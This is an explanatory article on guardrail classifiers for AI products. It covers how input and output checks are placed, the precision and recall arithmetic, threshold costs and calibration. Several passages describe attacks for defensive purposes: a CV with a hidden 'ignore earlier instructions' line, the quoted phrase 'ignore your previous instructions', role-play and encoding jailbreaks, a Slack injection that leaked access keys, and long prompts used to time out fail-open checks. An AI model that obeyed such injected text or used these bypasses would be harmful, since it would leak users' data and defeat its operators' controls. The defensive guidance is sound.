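# Input and output guardrails for AI products, and their precision and recall targets

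## What is a guardrail, and how is its accuracy measured?

A guardrail is a check outside the main model of an AI product. It inspects the text that goes into or comes out of that model, and can block the text, redact part of it, reroute it or log it. Some guardrails check the user's prompt before the model answers, and others check the answer before the user sees it. The main model is usually a large language model, which generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Companies use guardrails to stop abusive language, private information and anything else their policies forbid.

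A guardrail can be as simple as a list of banned phrases. More often, the decision comes from a guardrail model, a trained classifier that labels text as safe or unsafe and sometimes names the rule it breaks. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, a comparison made in partnership with NVIDIA (which builds guardrail models itself), likewise uses "guardrails" for the whole system of rules and filters and "guardrail model" for the classifier. Many of these classifiers are small language models. *TRACE* (2026), a safety benchmark for reasoning models, describes one series with 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

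### Guardrails and learned refusals

A chatbot without a guardrail will still refuse many requests because its developer has trained it to. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare answers, and training pushes the model towards the kind they prefer. Direct preference optimization also uses such comparisons, but without the separate reward model that the first method needs. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) groups both methods under alignment-based training, which builds safe behaviour into the language model, and treats external, modular guardrails as the other main line of work.

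A guardrail returns a verdict separate from the main model's answer, so a team can log that verdict, compare it with labelled examples, and adjust or replace the classifier without changing the main model. A learned refusal comes from the same parameters as every other answer, so the team has no separate score to measure or setting to adjust, and must retrain the model to change the behaviour reliably. *IntentionReasoner* (2025) likewise separates guard models, lightweight systems that detect and filter harmful text, from methods that train the main model directly.

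*PGuard* (2026) calls a guardrail "native" if it gets its safety signal from the protected model itself, and "external" if it runs a separate safety model over the query and the response. Only external guardrails fit the definition above.

Product teams commonly use both refusals and guardrails. Google's safety guidance for developers recommends classifiers even for a model already tuned for safety, since it can still produce harmful output. However, NIST (2025), the US standards institute, notes that attackers can target the detection models too, and that these may fail on the same inputs as the models they monitor.

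### Toxicity, personal data and jailbreak attempts

Toxicity is hateful, harassing, threatening or abusive language, as defined by a stated policy, and policies differ. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online*, the home page of a comment-scoring service from Google, defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make someone leave a discussion. *Taxonomy*, the glossary of Mozilla.ai's guardrail library, lists hate, harassment and profanity instead. Flagging a friendly swear word between friends would be correct under Mozilla.ai's definition but probably a false alarm under Perspective API's. Readers therefore need to know which policy the labellers applied to interpret an accuracy figure.

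A policy also has to cover harmless mentions of harmful subjects. Artificial Analysis wrote a broad safety policy for some of the models in its comparison. Requests for harmful content and harmful depictions violate that policy, but mentions for education, news, fiction or prevention do not. For example, a question about the deadliest terrorist attacks in history is safe under the policy.

Personal data, often called PII (personally identifiable information), is information that identifies a person, such as a name, address or card number. The legal concept is wider. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, in *CHAPTER I General provisions*, covers "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person", including someone who can be identified only indirectly, for example through location data or factors specific to their health, economic position or culture. Ireland's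 Data Protection Commission, in *What is personal data?*, gives names, addresses and health records as examples and acknowledges that some cases are unclear. Software can find a card number by its fixed format, but a phrase like "the only dentist in the village" has no such format and may identify someone just as well.

A jailbreak attempt is a prompt written to make a model give an answer its rules forbid. NIST defines it by the intention to get around restrictions on the model's output, for example by telling the model to play a character who has no rules, or by encoding the request so that the model can decode it but its safety training does not apply. A blunt request for something forbidden is harmful, but it is not a jailbreak attempt under this definition because the person has not tried to get past the refusal. A failed attempt still counts, so a classifier is correct to flag one that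 the main model would have refused anyway.

Prompt injection, a term people often use interchangeably with "jailbreak", is text, often inside a document or web page, written to replace the instructions a model was given. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a language model to score CVs. One candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its earlier instructions and approve the candidate for interview. The candidate needs no access to the recruiter's system, because the developer's instructions and the CV reach the model as one sequence of tokens, and nothing in the model enforces a boundary between them.

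In a jailbreak, the user attacks the rules that the model's owner has imposed. In the CV case (the indirect form of prompt injection), a third party attacks the user. Simon Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection", treats the two as different issues in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025). He worries that developers who equate prompt injection with jailbreaking tend to dismiss it as an embarrassment for the model vendor and leave their own users exposed. OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, an entry in a widely used list of security risks, instead classes jailbreaking as one form of prompt injection. Blue41, a security group at KU Leuven, suggests reconciling the two usages by treating jailbreaking as a goal and prompt injection as one method of reaching it.

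Disagreement over terms makes products harder to compare. Mozilla.ai's *Taxonomy* puts injections, jailbreaks and other attempts to override instructions into a single category. A detection rate for that category doesn't show how well a classifier detects injections or jailbreaks separately.

### From text to score to decision

A typical classifier first splits the text into tokens and represents each token as a list of numbers. A neural network combines these lists and ends with one number, z, for each category it has learned to recognise. The number can be anything from strongly negative to strongly positive, so a final step squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1, usually with the logistic function:

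s = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A z of 0 gives a score of 0.5, and a z of 2 gives about 0.88. For guardrail models that reply in words, the score can be the probability that the model assigns to "unsafe" as its next token.

A toxicity score usually expresses likelihood, but people easily mistake it for severity. According to an explanation on GitHub of one toxicity classifier's scores, a score of 0.8 for the comment "You are an idiot" is a prediction that 8 out of 10 people would find it toxic. A mild insult that everybody recognises can therefore score higher than a veiled threat that half the readers miss.

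The classifier flags text that scores above the threshold and passes the rest. The guardrail flags "You are an idiot" at a threshold of 0.7, the starting point suggested in the same GitHub exchange, but not at 0.9. Raising the threshold tends to produce fewer false alarms and more misses, and lowering it does the reverse. Teams normally choose the threshold with the help of labelled examples kept out of training, as in the *PGuard* experiments, which use a held-out validation set.

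Some guardrails return no score, so their users have no threshold to adjust. *Taxonomy* distinguishes guardrails that return a number from those that return only a yes or no, a category, or the position of the offending characters in the text. Returning positions is common for personal data, where the product may want to black out a phone number and keep the rest. A classifier with three labels gives its user a rough substitute for a threshold. Qwen3Guard, a family of models in the *PGuard* comparison, labels text as safe, "Controversial" or unsafe. *PGuard* ran it in a strict mode that counts controversial text as unsafe, but a more permissive product could let that text through.

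### Counting the errors

To measure a classifier, a team needs a set of messages for which it already knows the right answer, normally because people have labelled them under the policy. "Positive" means the classifier flagged the message, and "true" or "false" records whether it was right. Suppose a product receives 10,000 messages, of which 100 are harmful, and the classifier flags 180, of which 90 are harmful.

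| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 true positives (TP) | 90 false positives (FP) | 180 |
| Not flagged | 10 false negatives (FN) | 9,810 true negatives (TN) | 9,820 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

A false negative lets through content the product's owner meant to block, such as an insult, a customer's home address or an answer that the model's rules forbid. With a false positive, a user who made an ordinary request gets a canned refusal or no answer, which frustrates them and makes the product less useful.

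All the usual measures come from these four counts.

| Measure | Formula | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 90 / 180 = 50% |
| Recall | TP / (TP + FN) | 90 / 100 = 90% |
| False-positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | 90 / 9,900 = 0.9% |
| Specificity | TN / (TN + FP) | 9,810 / 9,900 = 99.1% |
| F1 | 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) | 0.64 |
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / all messages | 9,900 / 10,000 = 99.0% |

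Precision is the share of flagged items that violate the policy. Recall, which some studies call the detection rate, is the share of violating items that the classifier flags. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags, and specificity is one minus that rate.

People regularly confuse precision with the false-positive rate, since both are calculated from the number of false alarms. In the example, 90 of the 180 flags are false alarms, so precision is 50%. The false-positive rate is the same 90 false alarms divided by the 9,900 harmless messages, or about 0.9%. A vendor's advertised false-positive rate below 1% therefore doesn't guarantee that most flags will be right, because precision also depends on how rare harmful messages are in the product's traffic.

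Accuracy is a poor target. A classifier that never flags anything gets all 9,900 harmless messages right and all 100 harmful ones wrong, so its accuracy is 99.0%, the same as that of the classifier that caught 90 of the harmful messages. Google's teaching material on these metrics uses an example with the same proportions to warn against relying on accuracy when one class is rare. Recall makes the failure clear because it is zero for a classifier that flags nothing. Saylor Academy's *Accuracy, Recall, Precision, and Related Metrics* points out that precision is undefined in this case, since the formula divides zero by zero.

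A classifier can easily achieve high precision or high recall alone. If 100 of 10,000 messages are harmful, a classifier that flags every message has perfect recall but only 1% precision. One that flags only the most blatant message will probably have perfect precision but only 1% recall. F1 is low in both cases because it is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, a kind of average that stays close to the lower value. For the classifier that flags everything, F1 is about 2%, while the ordinary average is 50.5%.

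F1 also has a limitation, because it gives false positives and false negatives equal weight and ignores true negatives, as the equivalent formula 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) shows. A second classifier with the first one's figures swapped would have a precision of 90% and a recall of 50%. On the same 10,000 messages, it would flag about 56, of which about six are harmless, and miss 50 of the 100 harmful ones. Its F1 would also be 0.64. Artificial Analysis advises leaning towards whichever error harms the product less. On that basis, a child-safety service would do better with the first classifier and a creative-writing tool with the second.

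## What should be checked on the way in, and what on the way out?

An input guardrail reads the prompt before the main model answers, and an output guardrail reads the answer before the user sees it. Each lacks information that the other has. Suppose a customer tells an online shop's support assistant that order 123 is late and the courier is an idiot, asks it to cancel the order, and types out her full card number for the refund.

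### Following one request

The first input check looks for personal data. The shop already has the customer's payment details, so the assistant doesn't need her card number, and the guardrail can replace it with a placeholder. This check has to finish before the main model starts, because masking a number the model has already received achieves little. OpenAI's *Quickstart*, the introduction to its guardrails library, puts masking in a "preflight" stage that runs before the model is called.

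A toxicity classifier would probably flag the word "idiot" in a message from a customer whose parcel is late, but the shop would do better to log the flag and answer her than to refuse. The jailbreak classifier should not flag her message, though it might flag one that tells the assistant to play a manager who can refund any amount.

An input guardrail can't show whether the main model would refuse a jailbreak attempt, or whether an innocent question will get a harmful answer. A customer's question about who signed for her parcel is harmless, but the answer could contain a neighbour's name and phone number. Artificial Analysis gives the example of a media generator that produces an inappropriate image from a benign prompt.

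The main model then looks up the order and sends a request to run a tool, a software function that cancels the order. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* uses almost the same example to explain human approval. The assistant pauses before the cancellation, someone approves or rejects it, and the assistant continues from where it paused. An output guardrail could remove the sentence announcing the cancellation, but it would run too late to prevent the cancellation itself.

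Finally, the output guardrail checks the draft reply. It can catch the neighbour's phone number, an insult, or a refund that the shop's rules forbid, however innocent the prompt looked. But it may still lack context. A street address in the reply is a leak unless it is the customer's own, and the guardrail needs her account record to check that. A reply such as "yes, mix the two and wait ten minutes" also means little without the question, so some products use exchange classifiers, which assess the prompt and reply together.

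| Risk | On the way in | On the way out |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak attempt | The attempt shows in the prompt, whether or not it would work | Its success shows in the answer; a refused attempt may leave no trace |
| Personal data | The user types their own data or someone else's | The model reveals data from documents, tools, the conversation or its training |
| Toxicity | The user writes abuse or asks for it | The model writes abuse, or repeats it from the prompt or a document |

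Products differ in what they check in prompts and in answers. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* describes filters for its Azure OpenAI service that run on both, but the personal-data filter checks only answers, so it would not keep the customer's card number from the model. According to *Configure content filters*, the service by default filters hate, violence, sexual content and self-harm in both prompts and answers at medium severity and above, so "idiot" would probably pass.

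OpenAI's *Building Governed AI Agents* (2026) gives a sample policy for a private-equity firm's assistant. The policy checks for ten types of personal data in the prompt but only eight in the answer. US social security numbers are only on the input list, so the output check would let a leaked one through. The policy also checks for hateful and violent text only in the prompt, so it would miss any that the assistant writes. It blocks any prompt containing an email address or phone number, which may suit an investment firm, but a support assistant often needs one of them to find the customer's account.

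### What to do with a flagged message

The simplest action is to block. In Microsoft's service, a flagged prompt returns an error to the shop's software, and a flagged answer comes back empty or cut short, with a marker giving the reason. The shop has to turn either result into a message the customer can read. Sobolik and George's *LLM guardrails*, a guide from the monitoring company Datadog, suggests a fixed sentence explaining what the tool can help with.

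Slack, the workplace messaging service, usually responds with an AI-generated message instead of a fixed one. If a user asks its assistant to name their least productive colleague, the assistant says it can't answer and may suggest a different question. A generated reply is more helpful than a fixed one, but the model can also get it wrong. Slack lets administrators turn off its content filters, partly because the filters can block legitimate work such as searching for security information.

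Redaction removes the offending text and keeps the rest. It works well for card numbers and leaked passwords because the surrounding text is still useful, but poorly for jailbreak attempts. Deleting a known phrase like "ignore your previous instructions" can leave a role-play that achieves the same thing. Input guardrails built with NVIDIA's *NeMo Guardrails* toolkit can also rephrase the message.

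A team can also reroute a suspicious request to another model, perhaps one with no access to customer records or refunds, so that a customer flagged by mistake still gets an answer. A person judges unclear cases better but can take minutes or hours, so the shop can use human review only for a small share of requests. Only logging the request doesn't affect the customer.

How much precision the classifier needs depends on what the guardrail does with the messages it flags. In the earlier example of 10,000 messages, half of the 180 flags were false alarms. If the guardrail blocks every flagged message, it refuses 90 ordinary requests. If it reroutes them instead, those requests go to a slightly more limited assistant. A team can therefore set two thresholds, rerouting messages that score above the lower one and blocking only those that score above the higher one.

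Logs should record which check raised the flag and with what score. In the private-equity example, the test program blocks a question about whether the assistant has sensitive information on OpenAI, then prints that it has detected a prompt injection. It would print the same message whichever check had fired, and the question is also off-topic for a private-equity assistant, so a team relying on that message could credit the wrong classifier. Logs that keep whole prompts also create another copy of the customer's card number, and OpenAI advises removing personal data before storing them.

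### Delay, cost and streaming

An input check can run before the main model or alongside it. If the main model waits for the verdict, the shop pays only for the check when a prompt is blocked, but every customer waits a little longer. If both start together, a 0.2-second check adds no delay to a model that takes two seconds, but the shop pays for at least part of the answer to each blocked prompt. OpenAI recommends waiting when starting the main model is too expensive or too risky. A support assistant that can cancel orders is risky because it might act before the check has finished.

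An output check can't start until the model has written some text. But most chatbots stream their answers, so the user reads the first words while the model is still writing the rest. The guardrail must either hold the text back while checking it, or let the text through and interrupt the stream if it finds a problem.

NVIDIA's *Output Rail Streaming* explains one way to check an answer while it streams. The software collects 200 tokens by default and checks them. It then checks the next 200 together with the last 50 tokens of the previous chunk, so that a sentence crossing the boundary isn't cut in half. If a model writes 50 tokens per second, holding back the first chunk delays the first words by four seconds, plus the time for the check. Chunks of 50 tokens would reduce that wait to one second, but a 1,000-token answer would then need 20 checks instead of five.

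With the default settings, the check also never reads more than 250 tokens at once, so it may miss instructions that only look harmful over several paragraphs. Because the chunks overlap, the check can find a whole phone number that starts at the end of one chunk, but by then the user may already have the first half. *Qwen3Guard-Stream*, a streaming classifier, judges every token of the answer individually instead of checking in chunks.

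By default, NVIDIA's software sends each chunk to the user before checking it. If the check then finds a violation, the stream stops with an error, but the user has already received the text. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes the opposite default for Amazon's Bedrock service, which holds each chunk back until the check is complete. Bedrock also has a faster mode that sends chunks before the check is complete, but that mode can't mask personal data.

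OpenAI's library waits for the complete answer unless the developer turns streaming on. OpenAI warns that with streaming, violating content "may briefly appear". Someone could copy a phone number in that time. The shop should probably wait for the whole answer, since support replies tend to be short and a 100-token reply takes only two seconds to write at 50 tokens per second.

### When a check fails or times out

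If a guardrail crashes or takes too long, a system that fails open lets the text through unchecked, while one that fails closed blocks it. OpenAI calls its library's default mode "Fail-Safe", but it fails open, because it treats a check that couldn't run as having found no violation. A stricter mode raises an error instead.

Microsoft's filters also fail open. If the filtering system is down or too slow, the request completes without filtering, and the response includes an error message saying that the content was not filtered. A shop whose software doesn't check for that message would assume that every answer had passed the filter.

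Suppose the check in the earlier example fails on a random 1% of the 10,000 messages. If it fails open, recall drops from 90% to 89.1%. If it fails closed, the number of harmless messages it blocks rises from 90 to about 188.

Failing open looks like the better choice on these figures, but failures may not be random. An attacker who discovers that very long prompts make the check time out can use them to bypass it, which reduces recall on those prompts to zero. Failing closed prevents this, but a guardrail outage then takes down the whole assistant.

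The shop doesn't have to make the same choice at every step. For cybersecurity work, where an assistant may run commands against real systems, OpenAI advises failing closed if the review of an action times out. Refunds should fail closed too. Questions about delivery times could probably go unchecked for a few minutes without much harm.

### Retrieved documents and tool calls

A support assistant also reads help pages, order notes and emails, any of which may contain a prompt injection. The input guardrail has normally finished running by the time the assistant retrieves them. Sobolik and George describe a vulnerability in Slack's AI features that the security firm PromptArmor reported in August 2024. Injected instructions could make the AI return access keys from private channels. The attacker didn't have to belong to the targeted organisation, because the AI also read uploaded files, which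 could contain the instructions.

NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types* lists five kinds of check in NeMo Guardrails, and describes input and output checks as the most common. The other three are retrieval checks on documents, execution checks on tool calls and their results, and dialog checks that steer the conversation over several turns. In the shop, a retrieval check could discard an order note that tells the assistant to refund everything. An execution check could compare each refund with the price of the order and reject any that is larger, without needing a classifier.

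Microsoft has one filter for attacks that the user writes and another for instructions hidden in documents. The document filter works only if the developer embeds and formats the documents in the required way.

Checks on tool calls become more important when several agents (models that can use tools) share the work. In OpenAI's framework, input guardrails run only for the first agent, and output guardrails run only for the agent that writes the final answer. If a reception agent passes a customer to a refund agent, an input guardrail attached to the refund agent does not run. OpenAI therefore recommends putting the check next to the tool that takes the action. Its guardrails library runs the prompt-injection check before and after each tool call. By default, the library rejects a flagged call but lets the assistant continue and explain the problem to the user.

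### How much does the output side add?

*GuardrailAgent* (Chang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much input and output checks each contribute to detecting jailbreak attempts. The input check compares a prompt with about 2,400 known jailbreak prompts and with summaries of 30 research papers on attacks. The output check compares the answer with about 900 answers that earlier jailbreaks produced. The study ran more than 1,400 jailbreak prompts against ChatGLM3-6B, a small open model, and counted an attempt as detected if either check flagged it. It measured false positives on a separate set of 1,000 harmless prompts.

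| Guardrail | Detected at the input | Detected on either side | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GuardrailAgent | 93.1% | 93.9% | 1.6% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 67.6% | 72.0% | 0.1% |
| PromptGuard | 53.5% | input only | 0.6% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 39.5% | 39.6% | 2.2% |

The output check adds only 0.8 percentage points to GuardrailAgent's detection rate, and about two points when the guarded model is Vicuna-7B or GPT-3.5-turbo. Differences this small deserve little weight. For Llama Guard 4 on GPT-3.5-turbo, the paper reports a rate of 69.4% at the input alone and 69.1% at the input or output, although by its definition a second check can't lower the rate.

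Many jailbreak attempts fail, leaving no harmful answer for the output check to find. Chang and colleagues therefore ran another test using only the prompts that had made ChatGLM3-6B give an unsafe answer. GuardrailAgent's input check missed 13.7% of them, and its output check caught 15.9% of those misses. Together the two checks caught 88.5% of the prompts, so about one in nine got through. Llama Guard 4 missed 40.8% at the input and caught 13.7% of those misses at the output, for a total of 64.8% caught.

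The 15.9% is a rough figure because only 6.9% of the 1,440 attack prompts passed the input check, so it rests on about 100 prompts at most. It also describes only one design, which compares answers with stored ones and may miss new kinds of harmful answers. AutoDefense, which checks only answers, caught 47.3% of the successful jailbreaks, but that figure isn't directly comparable because it includes the easier cases that GuardrailAgent stops at the input.

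The output check can also improve the input check. When GuardrailAgent misses an attack at the input but catches it in the answer, it adds the prompt to its collection of known jailbreaks. The collection started empty, and after about 90 attack prompts the average detection rate at the input had risen from 3.3% to 80%. Attacks built on a fixed template were much easier to learn this way than attacks that another language model rewrites at each attempt.

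None of these results measure what an output check adds for personal data or toxicity. I expect it to add more there, because an input check cannot catch a phone number that the model leaks in reply to an innocent question.

The false-positive rates were measured under favourable conditions, because ChatGPT wrote the harmless prompts, including 100 role-plays, and real customers write less tidily. One of GuardrailAgent's false alarms was a request for a one-day itinerary in Rome. It resembled a travel-planning prompt in a public collection of jailbreaks, which evidently contains some ordinary prompts. At a rate of 1.6%, a shop that receives 10,000 harmless messages a day would wrongly flag 160 of them.

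The three guarded models are also old, dating from 2023, and Chang and colleagues chose them because their built-in protection is relatively weak. A current model would probably refuse more of these attacks, leaving fewer harmful answers for an output check to catch. GuardrailAgent also takes nearly seven seconds to check a prompt, which is too slow for most live chats.

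## How do the threshold and the traffic decide precision and recall?

A classifier's precision and recall both change when the team moves the threshold, and precision also depends on the share of harmful messages in the traffic.

### Moving the threshold

Take an invented product that receives 100,000 messages, of which 1,000 are harmful and 99,000 harmless. Its team tries three thresholds.

| Threshold | Harmful messages caught | False alarms | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision |
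|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 980 | 1,980 | 98% | 2% | 33% |
| Middle | 900 | 198 | 90% | 0.2% | 82% |
| High | 600 | 20 | 60% | 0.02% | 97% |

Lowering the threshold from high to middle catches another 300 harmful messages and adds 178 false alarms. Lowering it from middle to low catches only 80 more and adds 1,782 false alarms, or about 22 for each extra catch. Only about 4% of the flags added in this second step are correct, but overall precision is still 33% because it also counts the earlier flags.

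Lowering the threshold never reduces recall. Every message that scored above the old threshold also scores above the new one, so the guardrail catches at least as many of the same 1,000 harmful messages as before.

Precision usually falls as the threshold drops, since lower-scoring messages are more often harmless. But it can rise if the classifier gives its highest scores to a few harmless messages. Suppose two of the ten top-scoring messages are harmless and the next ten are all harmful. Lowering the threshold to include the second ten raises precision from 80% to 90%. *TWGuard* (Chu, Wang and Huang, 2026) reports a small dip in precision at the highest thresholds for versions of its guardrail model for prompts from Taiwan, because a few safe prompts scored among the highest.

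### Why precision falls when harm is rare

Let q be the prevalence, r the recall and f the false-positive rate. Out of N messages, qN are harmful, and the classifier catches rqN of them. The other (1 − q)N are harmless, and it flags f(1 − q)N of those. Precision is the number of correct flags divided by all flags, and N cancels out:

precision = rq / (rq + f(1 − q))

For the middle threshold above, r is 0.9, f is 0.002 and q is 0.01, which gives a precision of 82%, as in the table. In the next table, the classifier stays fixed at 95% recall and a 1% false-positive rate, and only the prevalence changes.

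| Prevalence | Correct flags per 100,000 messages | False alarms per 100,000 messages | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 47,500 | 500 | 99.0% |
| 7% | 6,650 | 930 | 87.7% |
| 1% | 950 | 990 | 49.0% |
| 0.1% | 95 | 999 | 8.7% |

A flag multiplies the odds that a message is harmful by r / f, the recall divided by the false positive rate, which is 95 here. If half the messages are harmful, the odds rise from 1:1 to 95:1. If one in 1,000 is harmful, they rise from 1:999 to 95:999, so a flagged message is still probably harmless.

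At a prevalence of 0.1% and a false-positive rate of 1%, raising recall from 95% to 100% lifts precision only from 8.7% to 9.1%. To reach 95% precision with recall still at 95%, the false-positive rate must fall to about 0.005%. The classifier would then make about five false alarms per 100,000 messages, alongside 95 correct flags.

Precision measured on a balanced test set, where half the messages are harmful, is a poor guide to precision on live traffic. A test set with a smaller share of harmful messages can also mislead. Chu and colleagues tested TWGuard on 665 prompts, 20% of them harmful, and measured 99.2% precision, 94.0% recall and a false-positive rate of 0.2%. With the same recall and false-positive rate, precision would be about 97% if 7.18% of prompts were harmful, as in their full collection, but only about a third if 0.1% were. The last estimate is uncertain because the published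 rates imply only one false alarm among 532 safe prompts.

Developers often balance the training data too, so that the classifier sees enough harmful examples. For instance, *ExpGuard* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) sampled real conversations to get a balanced mix of harmful and harmless prompts for a guardrail model covering finance, medicine and law. Balancing can make a classifier more likely to flag content. When Chu and colleagues trained a version of TWGuard on balanced data, recall rose to 96.2%, but the false-positive rate rose to 0.9%. If 0.1% of traffic were harmful, this version's precision would be just under 10%. It also had far fewer training examples (2,336 instead of 16,267), so balancing may not explain the whole difference.

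The formula assumes that recall and the false-positive rate stay the same when the traffic changes, but often they don't. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) tested guardrail models on harmless prompts that look dangerous, such as "how to kill a mosquito". WildGuard, an open guardrail model, wrongly flagged 23% of them. Suppose a classifier flags 0.2% of ordinary harmless messages but 23% of messages like these. If such messages made up 5% of a pest-control company's harmless traffic, the overall false-positive rate would be about 1.3%, more than six times the rate for ordinary messages.

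Teams also rarely know their prevalence exactly, and the flag rate is a poor guide to it. At 95% recall, a 1% false-positive rate and 0.1% prevalence, the classifier flags 1.09% of all traffic, about 11 times the share that is harmful. A team can correct for false alarms by estimating prevalence as q = (flag rate − f) / (r − f), where r is recall and f is the false-positive rate. But if the team assumes a false-positive rate of 1% when it is actually 1.05%, it will estimate a prevalence of 0.15%, about 50% too high. Labelling a random sample of traffic is more reliable, although the sample has to be large when harm is rare.

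### Choosing a threshold from the costs

The costs of the two errors determine where the threshold should be. Let C_FP be the cost of a false alarm, C_FN the cost of a miss, and p the probability that a particular message is harmful. Correct decisions cost nothing in this simple version. Flagging the message has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FP, because it is a mistake only if the message is harmless. Passing it has an expected cost of p × C_FN. Flagging is cheaper when

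p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) is the standard reference for this rule. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 99) = 0.01. Among 100 messages that each have a 1% chance of harm, flagging them all causes 99 false alarms on average and passing them all causes one miss, so the two options are equally bad. If a false alarm is four times as bad as a miss, the threshold is 4 / (4 + 1) = 0.8.

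Dividing the cost of a false alarm by the cost of a miss gives a threshold for the odds, which people can mistake for the slightly different threshold for the probability. *Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning*, from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, uses an example about bad loans in which a miss costs five times as much as a false alarm. A comment in its code gives the threshold as 1/5, which is correct for the odds, but the threshold for the probability is 1/6.

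Applying three sets of costs to the invented product shows how much the costs matter. Each figure is the total cost of the misses and false alarms in the first table.

| Cost of each error | Low threshold | Middle threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miss 99, false alarm 1 | 3,960 | 10,098 | 39,620 |
| Miss 1, false alarm 1 | 2,000 | 298 | 420 |
| Miss 1, false alarm 4 | 7,940 | 892 | 480 |

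Each threshold can be the best choice, depending on how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. A rough estimate is enough to choose between them, because the middle threshold is best whenever a miss is between about 0.6 and 22 times as bad as a false alarm. A team that can't decide whether a miss is five or ten times as bad would choose the middle threshold either way.

The same reasoning works for more than two actions. SLDS LMU, a statistics group in Munich, teaches the principle of choosing the action with the lowest expected cost. Suppose passing a harmful message or blocking a harmless one costs 10, while rerouting a message to a more limited assistant costs 1 if the message is harmless and 2 if it is harmful. The product should then pass messages with a probability of harm below about 0.11, reroute those between 0.11 and 0.82, and block the rest. If it could only pass or block,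 the threshold would be 0.5.

### Calibration

The cost rule requires a real probability, and a classifier's score may not be one even though it lies between 0 and 1. A classifier is calibrated if its scores match how often messages with those scores are harmful. For example, about 80 of every 100 messages that a calibrated classifier scores at 0.8 are harmful.

The rule gives wrong decisions when the classifier's scores aren't calibrated. Suppose a false alarm is four times as bad as a miss, so the threshold is 0.8, and the classifier gives a score of 0.95 to a group of messages of which only 60% are harmful. The product blocks them all. Every 100 messages then produce 40 false alarms, which are as bad as 160 misses, while letting them all through would have produced only 60 misses. Scores that are too low also cause wrong decisions. With a threshold of 0.01, a message that has a 3% chance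 of being harmful should be blocked, but it passes if the classifier scores it at 0.001.

Researchers usually measure calibration with expected calibration error. They group the predictions by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighting each gap by the size of its group. Suppose a classifier makes 800 predictions with 95% confidence, of which 85% are right, and 200 predictions with 60% confidence, of which 55% are right. The gaps are 10 and 5 percentage points, so the error is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 5 = 9 percentage points.

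A classifier can have a low calibration error and still be useless. If 0.1% of messages are harmful, a classifier that gives every message a score of 0.001 is perfectly calibrated but can't separate harmful messages from harmless ones. A poorly calibrated classifier can still rank messages well, because halving every score ruins the calibration without changing the order of the messages.

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested nine guardrail models on 12 datasets in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* and found that the models tended to be overconfident. The lowest average calibration error was 14.4% for prompts and 11.4% for answers. On a set of jailbreak attempts, WildGuard had an F1 of 92.8% but a calibration error of 34.9%, so a team couldn't have used its scores as probabilities even though it classified most of the prompts correctly.

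Newer models are not necessarily better. Lek and colleagues measured an average error of 13.8% for the largest Qwen3Guard model, 12.7% for Llama Guard 4 and 8.75% for their own LLaDA-Guard, the lowest of the 13 models they compared. That Qwen3Guard model was still the best at ranking harmful text above harmless text. On ToxicChat, a collection of prompts from real users, it ranked the prompts better than LLaDA-Guard did, but its F1 at a threshold of 0.5 was 69%, against LLaDA-Guard's 78%. Qwen3Guard would probably do better there with a different threshold.

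A change in prevalence also makes calibrated scores inaccurate. LLaDA-Guard compares how well a text fits the labels "safe" and "unsafe", then turns the result into a probability by assuming that the two are equally common, so a score of 0.99 means odds of 99:1 that the text is harmful. If 0.1% of live traffic is harmful, the odds become 99:999, and the real probability is about 9%. If a team applied the 0.8 threshold to the raw score, most of the messages it blocked would be harmless.

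The team can correct this by shifting z, the number that the logistic function turns into a score. To adjust from a prevalence of 50% to 0.1%, the team subtracts about 6.9, the natural logarithm of 999, from every z. The correction works only if the team has a good estimate of the live prevalence and if the live harmful and harmless messages otherwise resemble those in the original data.

Overconfidence needs a different correction, called temperature scaling, in which the team divides every z by a number T chosen using labelled examples. If T is 2, a z of 4 becomes 2, and the score drops from 0.98 to 0.88. The messages stay in the same order, so the classifier gets no better at telling harmful messages from harmless ones, but its scores better match how often messages are actually harmful. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) reports that temperature scaling reduced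 the calibration error of a guardrail for text and images from 4.3% to 1.5%.

The labelled examples should come from the product's own traffic. When Liu and colleagues chose T on one small dataset and applied it to the others, WildGuard's average error on prompts fell only from 14.4% to 14.0%. MD-Judge had been the best calibrated on answers, but its error rose from 11.4% to 14.5%.

Calibration also affects whether a threshold still works after the inputs change. *UniGuard* (2026) describes a guardrail that decides a case when its confidence is above a threshold and otherwise passes the case to a person or a stronger model. The experiment set the threshold on development data, then tested the guardrail on unfamiliar kinds of input, including the actions of AI agents. The calibrated version still decided about three-quarters of the cases. The uncalibrated version decided only about two-fifths,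 and its accuracy on them looked high because they were the easy ones.

Replacing the classifier is riskier still. *When to Assist and What to Suggest* (2026) compared six small models that decide when an assistant should offer a hint. The threshold that kept false alarms to 2% varied more than threefold between the models, and one model lost 28 points of F1 at another's threshold. The same problem would arise with guardrails, although this isn't a safety task. A team that upgrades its guardrail model should therefore choose the threshold again, even if the new model has better headline scores.

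### Comparing classifiers across thresholds

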